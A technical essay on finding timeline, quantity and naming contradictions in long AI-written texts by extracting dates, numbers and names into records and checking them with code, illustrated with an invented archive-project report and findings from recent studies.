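# Finding timeline and quantity contradictions in long AI outputs by structured extraction

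## What these contradictions are and how a table exposes them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write reports, stories and work logs many thousands of words long, and a text of that length can contradict itself. It may give two dates for one event, or a total that doesn't match the sum of its parts. One way to find such errors is to have a model copy the dates, numbers and names from the text into a table, then use ordinary code to check whether the entries can all be true together.

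Take an invented example. A language model has written a forty-page report on a project to digitise a city archive (neither the project nor the report exists). According to page 2, work began on 4 March. Page 11 puts the length of the work at six weeks, and on page 33 the handover of the finished archive falls on 2 April. Teams of 8, 11 and 9 people make up "all 30 staff". The project lead is Anna Berg near the beginning and Daniel Osei near the end. Each of these sentences looks fine on its own page, and someone reading at normal speed would probably pass over all of them. Side by side they look worse:

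| Page | Wording in the invented report | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Work began on 4 March" | start of work | 4 March |
| 11 | "the work took six weeks" | length of work | 42 days |
| 33 | "handover of the finished archive on 2 April" | handover | 2 April |
| 6 | "teams of 8, 11 and 9 people" | team sizes | 8, 11, 9 |
| 6 | "all 30 staff" | total staff | 30 |
| 3 | "Anna Berg, the project lead" | project lead | Anna Berg |
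| 38 | "our project lead, Daniel Osei" | project lead | Daniel Osei |

Adding 42 days to 4 March gives 15 April, so the handover of the finished archive, dated 2 April, comes thirteen days before the work ends. The three teams add up to 28 people, not 30. The project lead field has two values where one would be normal. Finding these contradictions takes a calendar and some addition, but no knowledge of the archive.

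Arithmetic on the table's three entries shows that they cannot all be correct, but not which one is wrong. The work may have taken four weeks, started in February, or ended later than the date on page 33.

### Consistent and still false

An internal contradiction is a set of two or more statements in one output that cannot all be true, whatever the facts outside it. In the invented report, any two of the three statements about time are compatible. Work can begin on 4 March and end by 2 April, and six weeks of work can begin on 4 March or end by 2 April. But the three statements cannot all be true, so a reader who compares sentences two at a time will miss the contradiction.

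*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests for conflicts of this sort. Each test packet holds 700 short memos with about 2,500 statements, and exactly 15 of the memos contain a claim that conflicts with the rest. In one example, a memo lists Ms Lee as the teacher of Algebra 101, another schedules her for Monday at 9 a.m., and a third schedules the teacher of that course for Friday at 2 p.m. According to the paper, the efficient approach is to read the packet once and organise its statements into "a reusable table or graph", because searching again for each suspicious claim means rereading the same memos and still missing some combinations.

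OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol named exactly the right 15 memos in 44% of packets when it read them directly. It did so in every packet, at about half the cost, when it worked through mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a model open files and run scripts. An answer with 14 of the 15 memos counts as a failure, so the 44% score does not mean that the model missed most of the conflicts. How the model uses files and scripts evidently matters a great deal, because its score fell to 10% with OpenCode, a program that gives the same kind of access.

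A factual error, unlike a contradiction, is a conflict between a statement and the world. Suppose someone corrects the archive report so that the handover falls on 15 April, there are 28 staff and Anna Berg leads the project throughout. The report is now consistent, but it could still be false if the work started in May and Anna Berg was never involved. Checking the text against itself would not reveal these errors.

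Researchers who classify language model errors generally distinguish self-contradiction from factual error. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination (fluent output without a basis in fact), defines logical inconsistency as contradictory propositions within one response, whether or not the response is accurate. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) also treats self-contradiction as a separate class of failure, and attributes it to an unstable picture of the situation rather than a gap in knowledge.

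Measurements also show this difference. In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade research reports from nine AI systems on several scales of 0 to 100. One scale measured whether the cited web pages supported the facts in the report, and another measured whether the report contradicted itself. Google's Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research scored 15.0 for support and 88.5 for consistency. A system that the team built on the model GLM-4.7 scored much higher for support (68.6) but lower for consistency (80.2). A report can therefore score well on consistency even when its citations support very little of it. The support score does not measure truth, because a statement can be true even if the page cited for it does not support it.

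If two statements about the real world contradict each other, at least one is false, and a checker can know this without looking anything up. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) uses this fact to detect errors. The paper counts any two logically inconsistent sentences from the same model as a self-contradiction, which is broader than internal contradiction because the sentences can come from different outputs. For ChatGPT in 2023, relevant online text could neither confirm nor refute 35.2% of the self-contradictions, so comparing sentences exposed errors that a web search would have left unresolved. But in 63.1% of the cases, both sentences were false. These percentages may well be different for current models, but deleting one of two conflicting statements still restores consistency while possibly leaving a false statement in place.

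A story about invented people has few outside facts to get wrong, but it can contradict itself as easily as any report.

### Extract, normalise and link, check, review

The route from the archive report to its three conflicts has four steps.

The first step is structured extraction, which turns free text into records with fixed fields, usually using a language model. A record is one event, quantity or attribute, with its values and the passage it came from. Each row of the table above is a record, and the second column holds its source span, the exact words the record is based on. Keeping the span takes little effort and helps someone check later whether the extraction is correct.

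The next step is to normalise and link. Normalising puts dates, durations and units in a comparable form, so "six weeks" becomes 42 days, and "the first Monday of March" becomes a calendar date if the text gives the year. Linking means deciding which mentions refer to the same person, event or quantity. The result depends heavily on these decisions, but the finished table doesn't show them. The table above, for example, depends on the assumption that "the work" on page 11 is the whole job that ended with the handover on page 33. If page 11 covers only scanning, and cataloguing took additional time, the dates are even further apart. If it refers to six weeks of labour shared by three people, the dates may be consistent.

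Then comes the mechanical check, a test that code runs on the records, such as a sum or a comparison of dates. The archive report needs three of them:

- start of work + length of work ≤ handover
- sum of the team sizes = total staff
- number of different values for the project lead ≤ 1

The first fails because 15 April is later than 2 April, the second because 28 is not 30, and the third because there are two names. The third rule is less reliable than the second because addition always holds, whereas "one project lead" is an assumption about how projects work. Two people can share the post, or one can take over from the other partway through the project, in which case each statement is true for different weeks.

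This is why the last step is to review the flags. A flag warns that certain records appear to conflict, and a person or a second model has to go back to the source spans and decide whether they do. Page 20 may report that Daniel Osei took over in mid-March, or two managers may belong to the staff but to no team, though in that case "make up all 30 staff" is still badly put. Stories need even more care, because arithmetic can't show whether an apparent contradiction is deliberate. In *Lost in Stories*, a study of contradictions in model-written fiction, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that some are, for example when an author holds back information for a surprise ending.

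Precision and recall measure how well the whole procedure works. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags. If the archive report contains five contradictions and a checker raises four flags, three of them correct, the checker's precision is three out of four, or 75%, and its recall is three out of five, or 60%.

Missing a date during extraction lowers recall, because code cannot compare a value that is not in the table. Merging two separate events during linking lowers precision, because the code then reports conflicts between statements about different things. A careful review can raise precision by removing false flags, but it does not find contradictions that were never flagged. High precision alone is therefore weak evidence that a checker works well. If a checker raises only one flag in a text with fifty contradictions,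 and that flag is correct, its precision is 100%.

### Four ways to divide the work

Checking systems differ in how much they leave to a language model and in when they check. Four designs are worth considering separately, because evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

The simplest method is to give the whole text to a model judge, a language model that reads an output and reports whether, and where, it contradicts itself. This requires no records or code. Ma and colleagues used this method to obtain their consistency scores, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge. It searched the complete report for contradictions, and the number it found determined the score. The great advantage of this method is its breadth, because nobody has to decide beforehand which fields matter, and a judge may find a conflict that no one would have thought to test for. But a result of no contradictions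 is hard to interpret. If the judge finds nothing in the archive report, it may have compared page 2 with pages 11 and 33 and made an arithmetic mistake, or it may never have compared the three pages.

A second possibility is to have one model call extract passages and another compare them, as ConStory-Checker, the tool that Li and colleagues built for stories, does. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, includes a similar procedure. It uses one prompt to request between 5 and 15 factual statements from a chatbot's reply, with the entities and quantities in them, and another to check those statements for contradictions, including conflicts of time, attributes and quantity. The comparing model receives a short list instead of a long text, and readers can check the list afterwards to see what the model was given.

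Such a design still leaves the arithmetic to the model, and its details determine what it can find. Fifteen statements may be enough for a chatbot's reply, but a forty-page report contains hundreds, so most would never be compared. A system that compares passages only in pairs will also miss the date conflict in the archive report unless two of the three facts are in the same passage.

Alternatively, a model can extract the values and code can compare them, as in the steps above. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe one example, the numerics module of Skepthical, an automated reviewer of scientific papers. They favor code for the comparison partly for accountability, because anyone can read the code and run it again, whereas they call a single answer from a model "opaque and non-reproducible". That seems right for the comparison but not for the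 extraction, where a model still chooses and copies the values, and the code will use a misread number as if it were correct. The design also finds only the kinds of conflict for which somebody has written a test.

In the remaining design, the system keeps records while it writes and tests each new part against them before going on. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a story-writing system that does this scene by scene. For the archive report, the start date and the six weeks would already be on record when the model drafted page 33, so the system would send the draft containing 2 April back for repair before any later page could build on it. Because the checker has to be part of the writing process, someone who receives a finished report from elsewhere has to choose one of the other three designs.

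## Why longer outputs contain more of them

We should expect longer outputs to contain more contradictions, since a forty-page report has more dates that can clash than a two-page memo. Whether they also contain more per page is less obvious. If they do, length itself must make language models less consistent; otherwise, long texts have many errors mainly because they contain more text.

### Counts and density

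*Lost in Stories* (Li et al., March 2026) found that the number of contradictions in AI-written stories rose roughly linearly with story length. Its test set, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A range of models wrote the stories, and a judge model counted the contradictions. The correlation between length and errors was 0.478 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

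It is easy to read too much into these figures. If the number of errors grows in proportion to length, then error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words, stays the same. And a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. The DeepSeek model had twice the correlation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their densities were almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.52 errors per 10,000 words. The way the data are grouped may also matter, because Li and colleagues plot the average number of errors for each band of length, and averages follow a line more closely than single stories do. Long stories were scarce for the DeepSeek model too: only five passed 8,000 words. (The length bands in the paper's table for this model add up to 2,080 stories, although it wrote 2,000, so even that count is approximate.)

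The models also chose their own lengths. Every prompt asked for a long story, but some models wrote short ones. Prompts that lead to longer stories may also call for larger casts or more complicated plots, and that complexity could be causing the extra errors.

The tests of the story-writing system ConWriter come closer to an experiment on length. Li and colleagues gave newer models the same 20 prompts three times, requiring at least 3,000, 6,000 and then 12,000 words. When three of these models wrote without ConWriter's records and checks, their average error density at the three lengths was 0.41, 0.44 and 0.36. This is roughly flat, but 20 stories per model at each length is a very small sample when most stories contain no errors. For example, the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano work out to no errors in its 20 shortest stories and two in its 20 longest. Six older models, also writing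 without ConWriter, all had a lower density at 12,000 words than at 3,000.

If contradictions per word fall as texts get longer, the judge may be missing more of them. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found signs of this in book-length stories. A judge model that read whole stories reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, only two and a half times as many in five times the text. They therefore had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words.

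The table gives the densities measured this way for two models, each tested with two kinds of memory. With the first kind, the model rewrote a summary of the story so far after every chapter. With the second, it kept structured records of characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and could search or reread earlier chapters. The figures exclude abandoned plot threads, which the judge counted over the whole story and which would inflate the density for the longest stories.

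| Model and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 8.49 | 10.21 | 10.25 | 10.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 5.79 | 7.78 | 7.43 | 7.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, records | 6.06 | 7.82 | 8.14 | 6.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, records | 5.80 | 6.64 | 6.15 | 5.31 |

These densities are far higher than those in the other two studies, but the judge was different and often counted one error several times, so only the trend along each row is informative. With a summary, density rises by 25% for one model and 28% for the other between 10,000 and 100,000 words, with most of the rise before 20,000. With records, it ends close to where it began. Missed errors are a less likely explanation for the flat rows here, since the judge reported all 120 contradictions that Wan and Chen planted, including some whose two halves were about 100,000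 words apart. But the planted contradictions were explicit and conspicuous, which natural ones often aren't.

The best current estimate is that a text ten times as long contains about ten times as many contradictions, or somewhat more if the model relies on a summary. Most of the increase is due to the greater quantity of text, and the other explanations apply only to the rest.

### Where in the text they fall

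For each contradiction in ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues recorded where it appears in the story and where the fact it contradicts appears. They say the contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through, but their averages fit this only loosely. Of the seven error types in their table, only absolute time conflicts (48.9%) and quantity conflicts (40.6%) have an average position in that range. Four other types average between 34% and 40%, and perspective slips average 12.2%.

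A conflict of absolute time, such as two dates for one event, appears on average 29.7% of the text's length away from the fact it contradicts, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. For a slip of perspective, where the narrator changes from "I" to "she", the average distance is only 4.7%, or about 420 words. Comparing each paragraph with its neighbours would therefore catch many slips of perspective but miss most conflicting dates.

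Both findings can be compared with chance. Two passages picked at random from a text are on average a third of its length apart, and the later one is on average two thirds of the way through. The distance for dates is close to that third, but the contradictions come much earlier than chance would predict. This is hard to explain if models lose control as facts accumulate, because the last chapters should then be the worst. Perhaps stories state more of their checkable facts near the beginning. The judge could also be responsible, if it reports errors in the opening more reliably than errors near the end.

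Li and colleagues also measured how uncertain two small Qwen models from Alibaba were while writing the contradictory passages. At each point, a language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, is 0 when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens each have probability 1/2. The larger model's entropy averaged 1.14 bits over whole stories and 1.28 bits in contradictory passages, a 12% increase. The smaller model's averaged 1.07 and 1.28 bits, a 19% increase.

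They suggest using high entropy as an early warning that triggers a check. The difference in entropy is real, but it may have less to do with error than they think. Names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even when they are right, and erroneous passages presumably contain more of them than the average sentence. It would be fairer to compare wrong dates with correct ones. Also, someone who receives a finished text usually doesn't have the probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

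### More facts to keep compatible

The most intuitive explanation is that every new statement has to agree with all the earlier ones. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n statements, and any pair could contradict each other. Going from 100 statements to 1,000 therefore raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500, about a hundredfold increase.

Wan and Chen write that the burden of consistency grows faster than length. They don't test this claim, but their measurements allow a rough test. If a story yields 100 records per 10,000 words, the judge has 4,950 pairs to compare in a 10,000-word story. In a 100,000-word story, the last 100 records form 94,950 pairs with one another and with the 900 records before them, about 19 times as many. If every pair were equally likely to conflict, the density of contradictions in the last 10,000 words should also be about 19 times as high, but with a summary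 as memory, it was about a quarter higher.

The prediction fails so badly because most pairs of records can't conflict. In the archive report from the previous section, for example, the size of a scanning team can't contradict the name of the project lead. Two records can usually conflict only if they concern the same person, event or quantity, and a new chapter mostly adds new events instead of restating old ones. If each new record shares a subject with only a few earlier ones, the number of pairs that could conflict grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

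The idea that models contradict themselves more in longer outputs because there are more pairs of statements is therefore an inference, and the evidence is against its simple form. The pair count does describe the workload of a checker that compares every record with every other. Checking for conflicts among three statements, like the start date, duration and handover in the archive report, takes even more work, because 100 records contain 161,700 possible triples.

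### Keeping track of what has changed

Some facts are supposed to change. A character may pick up a key in chapter 2, lend it to a friend in chapter 5 and get it back in chapter 9. The writer of chapter 10 has to know who has the key now, which depends on all three events and their order.

Language models may not be well suited to tracking a changing state. Most are transformers, which process the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers, whereas tracking a changing state seems to call for one update after another. Researchers often study the problem with shuffles, as in the game where someone swaps cups and the player has to say which one hides the ball.

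In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers on such shuffles and found that they consistently learned one of two working methods. One resembles an associative scan, a known shortcut that merges neighbouring swaps into pairs, the pairs into fours and so on, so that 100 swaps take about seven rounds. The other first rules out some arrangements by checking whether the number of swaps is odd or even, then applies the same kind of scan. Transformers can therefore learn to track a state, at least when trained to do so.

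*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented shuffles as computer code with printouts that reveal the state along the way. Transformers failed at this task, but certain linear recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one token to the next, did well.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied language models on problems in ordinary language where things are put somewhere, moved or removed. The models collected the relevant information all at once, at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating a picture of the situation after each change. They handled removals with a kind of internal tag that suppresses the removed item globally. This caused errors, which the team predicted from the mechanism and then observed. Cancelling the tag solved part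 of the problem.

All three are experiments, but none involves a long story. The same weakness may plausibly make a character use a key she has already given away, but this is an inference. The closest test comes from Wan and Chen, who removed parts of their story-writing system and counted contradictions in the last part of 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the full system, the density of contradictions, this time including abandoned plot threads, was 8.35. Without the structured records, it rose to 9.40, even though the model looked things up in earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31. Without the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters, it rose to 9.79.

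This is good evidence that models contradict themselves less when they have access to what they have already written. It is weaker evidence about facts that change, because the records contained past events and unfinished plot threads as well as each character's current state. Part of the benefit may come from remembering facts that never changed.

### Small errors that compound

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then t steps all succeed with probability p^t. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and calculate how many steps H a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s:

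H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of s = 0.5, a per-step accuracy of 99% allows a task of 69 steps, and an accuracy of 99.9% allows 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy therefore allows a task about ten times as long.

Compounding lowers the chance that a text has no mistakes, but it doesn't raise the error rate. At 1% per step, a model makes on average one mistake in 100 steps and ten in 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp make roughly half an error per 10,000 words in ConStory-Bench. If errors occur independently at that rate, a text of 10,000 words has a probability of about 0.61 of containing none. For 100,000 words, the probability is 0.61^10, or less than 1%, so almost every text of that length would contain a contradiction.

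Independence and constant accuracy are both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, answered without reasoning first, it was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have had to be about 95% per turn to produce that result, well below what the model achieved at the start.

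Accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, so a fixed error rate can't fully explain failures on long tasks, at least for these models.

### Errors already in the text

One possible reason for the decline is that a model's earlier mistakes become part of its input. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers may well continue with another one. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with their own, controlling what share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

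Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell in both groups, and the larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It has the most direct experimental support of the explanations considered here, because they varied only the suspected cause.

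This effect may not apply to many current models. When the team tested Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In models that don't reason, deleting the history also reduced the effect, but asking them to check their own answers did not completely remove it. The two models in Wan and Chen's stories ran with reasoning switched on. This is consistent with the modest rise in density in those stories, but nobody has tested whether reasoning caused it.

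The result for running totals is also hard to apply to stories because a model writing a story has to rely on what it has already written. In the adding task, the model can ignore its previous answers and work out the sum again from the list, but the only source for a character's date of birth is the story itself. Once the text gives two dates, the next passage that mentions her age will contradict one of them, however carefully the model reasons. One early mistake can therefore produce a series of contradictions, and a checker that counts them separately will report more errors than the model made. We don't know how much of the rise with length comes from such series, because the studies of stories count contradictions without tracing them back to the first mistake.

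## Turning the text into records

It helps to write down the checks before extracting anything, because they determine which fields the records need. The three checks on the archive report need a start date, a duration, a handover date, the team sizes, the staff total and the name of the project lead. The extractor can ignore everything else in the forty pages. Each extra field gives the model another value to misread, but no check can run without the fields it depends on.

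### Choosing the checks

A check needs a rule about which values exclude each other. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026), which describes a system for retrieving information from complex documents, includes a prompt with useful rules. Two birthplaces for one person conflict, because everybody has only one. Two chief executives of one company conflict if their terms overlap, and perhaps also if the text gives no dates. But values that differ only in level of detail, such as Shanghai and China, can both be right.

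Some rules apply within one event and others across several. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) had language models invent events for 2030 to 2035. They then checked that a typhoon's severity matched its wind speed and that no two disasters shared a place and time. People had to edit about 35% of the entities to make the facts consistent.

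### What a record contains

Three types of record cover most checks:

| Type | Fields | Example from the archive report |
|---|---|---|
| Event | participants, place, start, end, duration | digitisation work; place: city archive; duration: six weeks; other fields blank |
| Quantity | what is counted, value, unit, scope, date | staff; value: 30; unit: people; scope: whole project; date blank |
| Attribute | entity, property, value, validity interval | the project; property: project lead; value: Anna Berg; validity interval blank |
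| All types | source span, speaker, status | "the work took six weeks", page 11; speaker: narrator; status: asserted |

The scope of a quantity keeps the code from comparing the 30 staff of the whole project with the 9 people in one team. The validity interval is the stretch of time during which an attribute is said to hold. It lets the code tell a change of project lead from a contradiction. (FactTrack, a system for checking story outlines, works out such intervals from the facts that hold before and after each event.)

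Many fields in the table are blank, and they should stay blank unless the text states a value. The extractor shouldn't calculate that six weeks from 4 March is 15 April, because the checking code does that later. A model that fills in missing values may also choose an end date that fits the handover, which would remove the contradiction before the code runs.

For a similar reason, each statement should have its own record, even if several concern the same event. A single record for the digitisation work would have only one slot for the start date, so if the text gave two, the model would have to drop one. Li and colleagues' ConStory-Checker instead records contradictions that the model has already found. Each entry holds the two conflicting quotes and their locations.

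The status field records whether the text presents something as asserted, planned, imagined or reported. A plan on page 5 to hand over the archive on 27 March doesn't conflict with a handover on 2 April, because projects run late. The code should still keep plans, because two descriptions of the same plan can contradict each other. It should usually compare plans with plans and assertions with assertions.

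Recording the speaker matters when a text reports a claim without presenting it as fact. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) built a system in which a model extracts dates from legal documents and code calculates deadlines from them. In one employment case, the model extracted a dismissal date that the claimant had argued for but the tribunal had rejected. A speaker field would at least show that the date came from the claimant. Characters in stories lie and misremember, so this problem is probably even more common in fiction.

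### Extracting the records

If the text fits into the model's input, the simplest approach is to provide it whole. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, compared this with splitting the text into four chunks. They used two models to extract 224 facts from Chinese test records into a form with 76 fields. With chunks, the number of missed facts rose from none to two for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from one to seven for Alibaba's Qwen-plus. The difference is small and comes from one set of documents, but it is in the expected direction, because chunking can separate a value from the heading that explains it.

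A very long text may still need to be split into chunks, since it can yield thousands of records and models tend to do worse when they have to report more at once. A compromise is to have the model read the whole text once for each type of record. The system in *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (Duran, Tobler and Vallières, 2026) does something similar. It collects information about hospital software from web pages, reading each whole page once to find a product's customers and once to find the other products it connects to.

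If the text has to be split into chunks, the model should receive a list of the people, organisations and events found so far, with their aliases and titles. For the archive report, the list would include Anna Berg, the project lead, so that the model could interpret "she" or "the project lead" on page 33. The list should also include the last date mentioned, so that the model can interpret phrases like "two days later". Overlapping the chunks by a paragraph or two also helps. However, a mistake in the list affects every later chunk.

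#### Fixed fields or free text

A fixed schema specifies exactly which fields the model should fill in. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* instead collects statements in ordinary language and uses a second prompt to compare them. Free text can hold facts that nobody anticipated, but code cannot do arithmetic on it directly.

I̶t is tempting to compromise by fixing the record types but letting the model name the properties.

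When the model chooses its own property names, different names for the same property fail to match. The deadline system that Zhyrko and colleagues built often found the right date but labelled it "dismissal", while the statute used the term "effective date of termination", so the code did not connect the two. It is safer to give the model a list of permitted property names, with one extra category for anything that doesn't fit.

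#### One extractor or two

A second extractor, preferably from a different model family, can reveal omissions. If one model returns a handover date and the other doesn't, someone can check the passage. Wu and colleagues compare two models for this reason, and Skepthical, the automated reviewer of scientific papers, also uses two extractors. All of DeepSeek's errors in the satellite tests were items missing from lists, so checking the quotes it returned could not have revealed them. Two models can still miss the same fact. If one returns "2 April" and the other "12 April", that difference alone doesn't show that the text contradicts itself.

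### Confirming the source span

The prompt should ask for an exact copy of each source span so that code can check whether the span occurs in the text. This check catches many invented records and takes almost no computation. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) uses a prompt that requires spans to be "character-for-character identical" to the text.

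Models don't always quote verbatim when asked to. *EVis+* (2026) checked 1,338 passages that its system had quoted from geoscience papers. Only 24.1% were verbatim, while 41.9% were at least 90% similar to the original and 26.8% were looser paraphrases. About 7% didn't match any text closely enough to count.

However, a failed search doesn't prove that the model invented the quote. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), code found 90.12% of 5.4 million quotes about plants and animals in the expected text. Searches for some of the others failed only because the database stored quotation marks differently, or because the quote came from another field.

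Models also join two passages from a source and leave out the words between them. This happened in about one in eleven of the quotes that Duran and colleagues collected, and their code replaces such a quote with the complete passage from the page. *GRACE* (2026), which checks quotations from Canadian laws, sorts them into levels: exact matches, matches after ignoring spacing or formatting, quotes assembled from fragments that are all in the source, and quotes with only some or none of their fragments in the source. For contradiction checking, the fragments should also appear in the right order, as Wu and colleagues require.

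I would not accept near matches for numbers or names. "Handover of the finished archive on 2 April" and the same words with "12 April" are about 98% similar, but the checker is meant to detect that difference.

 Names and numbers should match exactly, whatever tolerance the code allows for the words around them.

*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) points out that even an exact match shows only that the words are in the text, not that they support the record. For example, the model could quote a sentence that gives 2 April as the date of the handover, but record it as the start of the work. Code can confirm that the date is in the quote, but somebody has to read the sentence to see which event it belongs to. Short quotes make this harder, so Duran and colleagues ask for enough neighbouring text to include the two names and the words that connect them.

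### Normalising dates and amounts

The extractor should copy the original wording, and code should convert it wherever possible. One record in the legal study gave the same period as "three months" in one field, 90 days in another and 30 in a third. If the model had copied only "three months", the record would not have contained conflicting values. Zhyrko and colleagues also keep months as months until the starting date is available, because a month from 4 February 2026 is 28 days and a month from 4 March is 31.

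Suppose the archive report is dated 20 April 2026 and contains this sentence: "The scanners arrived on Friday 6 March, and training began the following Tuesday." Training began on 10 March, but a program that counts from the report's date gets 21 April, almost three weeks after the handover on page 33, and raises a false alarm. The record therefore needs to include the date that a relative expression counts from. If the text doesn't give that date, guessing is risky. The legal system used a fixed default date and placed an event from a 1984 document in 2020, so the team switched to the earliest full date in each document.

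Vague expressions need a range. "Q3" runs from 1 July to 30 September in a calendar year, but from October to December if the city's financial year begins in April. An event "in Q3" happened within that range but didn't necessarily last three months, so the record should hold the earliest and latest possible dates separately from the duration. "About a dozen volunteers" could become 10 to 14, so a later mention of 11 volunteers is fine, while 25 is worth flagging. The exact limits are a matter of judgement and are best set before looking at the results. The code should report a definite contradiction only if no combination of values within the ranges is consistent.

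Unit conversions can also add precision that the text never had. Wu and colleagues convert 637.7 m/s² to 65 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, rather than to 65.005 g. A strict comparison would treat 65.005 g as different from "65 g" elsewhere in the text.

Time zones can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the archive's office in Berlin sends a batch of scans at 09:00, and a contractor in Toronto confirms receipt at 03:20 on the same date. On 4 March 2026, the confirmation would come 20 minutes after the scans were sent. On 10 March, the same times would put the confirmation 40 minutes before the scans were sent, because Toronto had changed to summer time on 8 March and Berlin had not. The record should therefore include the place of each event, so that code can look up the offset for that date. If the text gives no place, the order of two close times may be impossible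 to determine.

### Linking mentions

Suppose page 9 of the archive report introduces Tomas Berg, a scanning technician. Page 14 reads "Berg left the project on 13 March", and on page 27, Anna Berg approves the last scans on 30 March. If the system links "Berg" on page 14 to Anna instead of Tomas, the code will falsely report that she approved scans 17 days after leaving, even if everything else in the records is correct.

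Another linking error can hide a real contradiction. Page 21 says that the team delivered the finished archive to the city on 17 April, while page 33 dates the handover to 2 April. The delivery and the handover are the same event, so the dates conflict. If the system records them as separate events, each has only one date and the code can't detect that conflict. It would still detect that six weeks of work don't fit before 2 April, but it wouldn't show that the report also gives a date that does fit, which is the best clue to the cause.

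Job titles can also cause errors. Anna Berg may be "the project lead" on page 3 and "the head of digitisation" on page 17. If she is counted as two people, a management group of four becomes a group of five, and the code reports a wrong total.

Duran and colleagues link names in stages. Their system first looks for an exact match with a known name, then tries standardised spellings and approximate matches, and asks a model only if these fail. This works well for a hospital with several spellings, but "Berg" matches both Anna and Tomas. Context has to decide, and Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Is 20/20*, include it in a score for each possible match:

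score = α · name similarity + β · shared company + γ · closeness in time

Shared company is how often the candidate appears with the other people and things in the passage, and α, β and γ are weights. If page 14 is about scanning, the shared company term should favour Tomas. The formula always selects the highest-scoring candidate, however small the lead. A contradiction checker should leave close cases unresolved and mark any flag that depends on them as uncertain.

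It also shouldn't use the disputed value to decide whether two mentions belong together. Zhyrko and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their system on pairs of documents with planted contradictions. They changed it to treat a difference between two stated periods as a possible dispute, rather than as evidence that the mentions were unrelated, and to link sentences that were identical except for their values. After these changes and one other, it found all five contradictions in the development set, but only one of four in a new set. In one of the misses, the extractor had named an event in Dutch in one run and in English in the next.

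### Two current systems for dated events

Two recent systems show how much of this procedure already exists, although neither looks for contradictions. Min, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *TimelineAgent*, build timelines from collections of news articles. Each line of a timeline has a position, a date and one or more mentions of an event, for example:

`1 2005-11-27 2-3-earthquake; 11-5-earthquake`

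The last part means that the earthquake appears in sentence 3 of document 2 and sentence 5 of document 11. For a single long output, chapter or page numbers could replace the document numbers. An X stands for an unknown part of a date, so "in 2004" becomes 2004-XX-XX.

This notation is compact but can't express every range. In one example from the test data, an article of 2 May 2025 reports that something happened "this week", and the annotators entered 2025-05-XX. But 2 May was a Friday, so the week began on 28 April, and the entry excludes three of its five working days. Recording an earliest and a latest date would avoid the problem.

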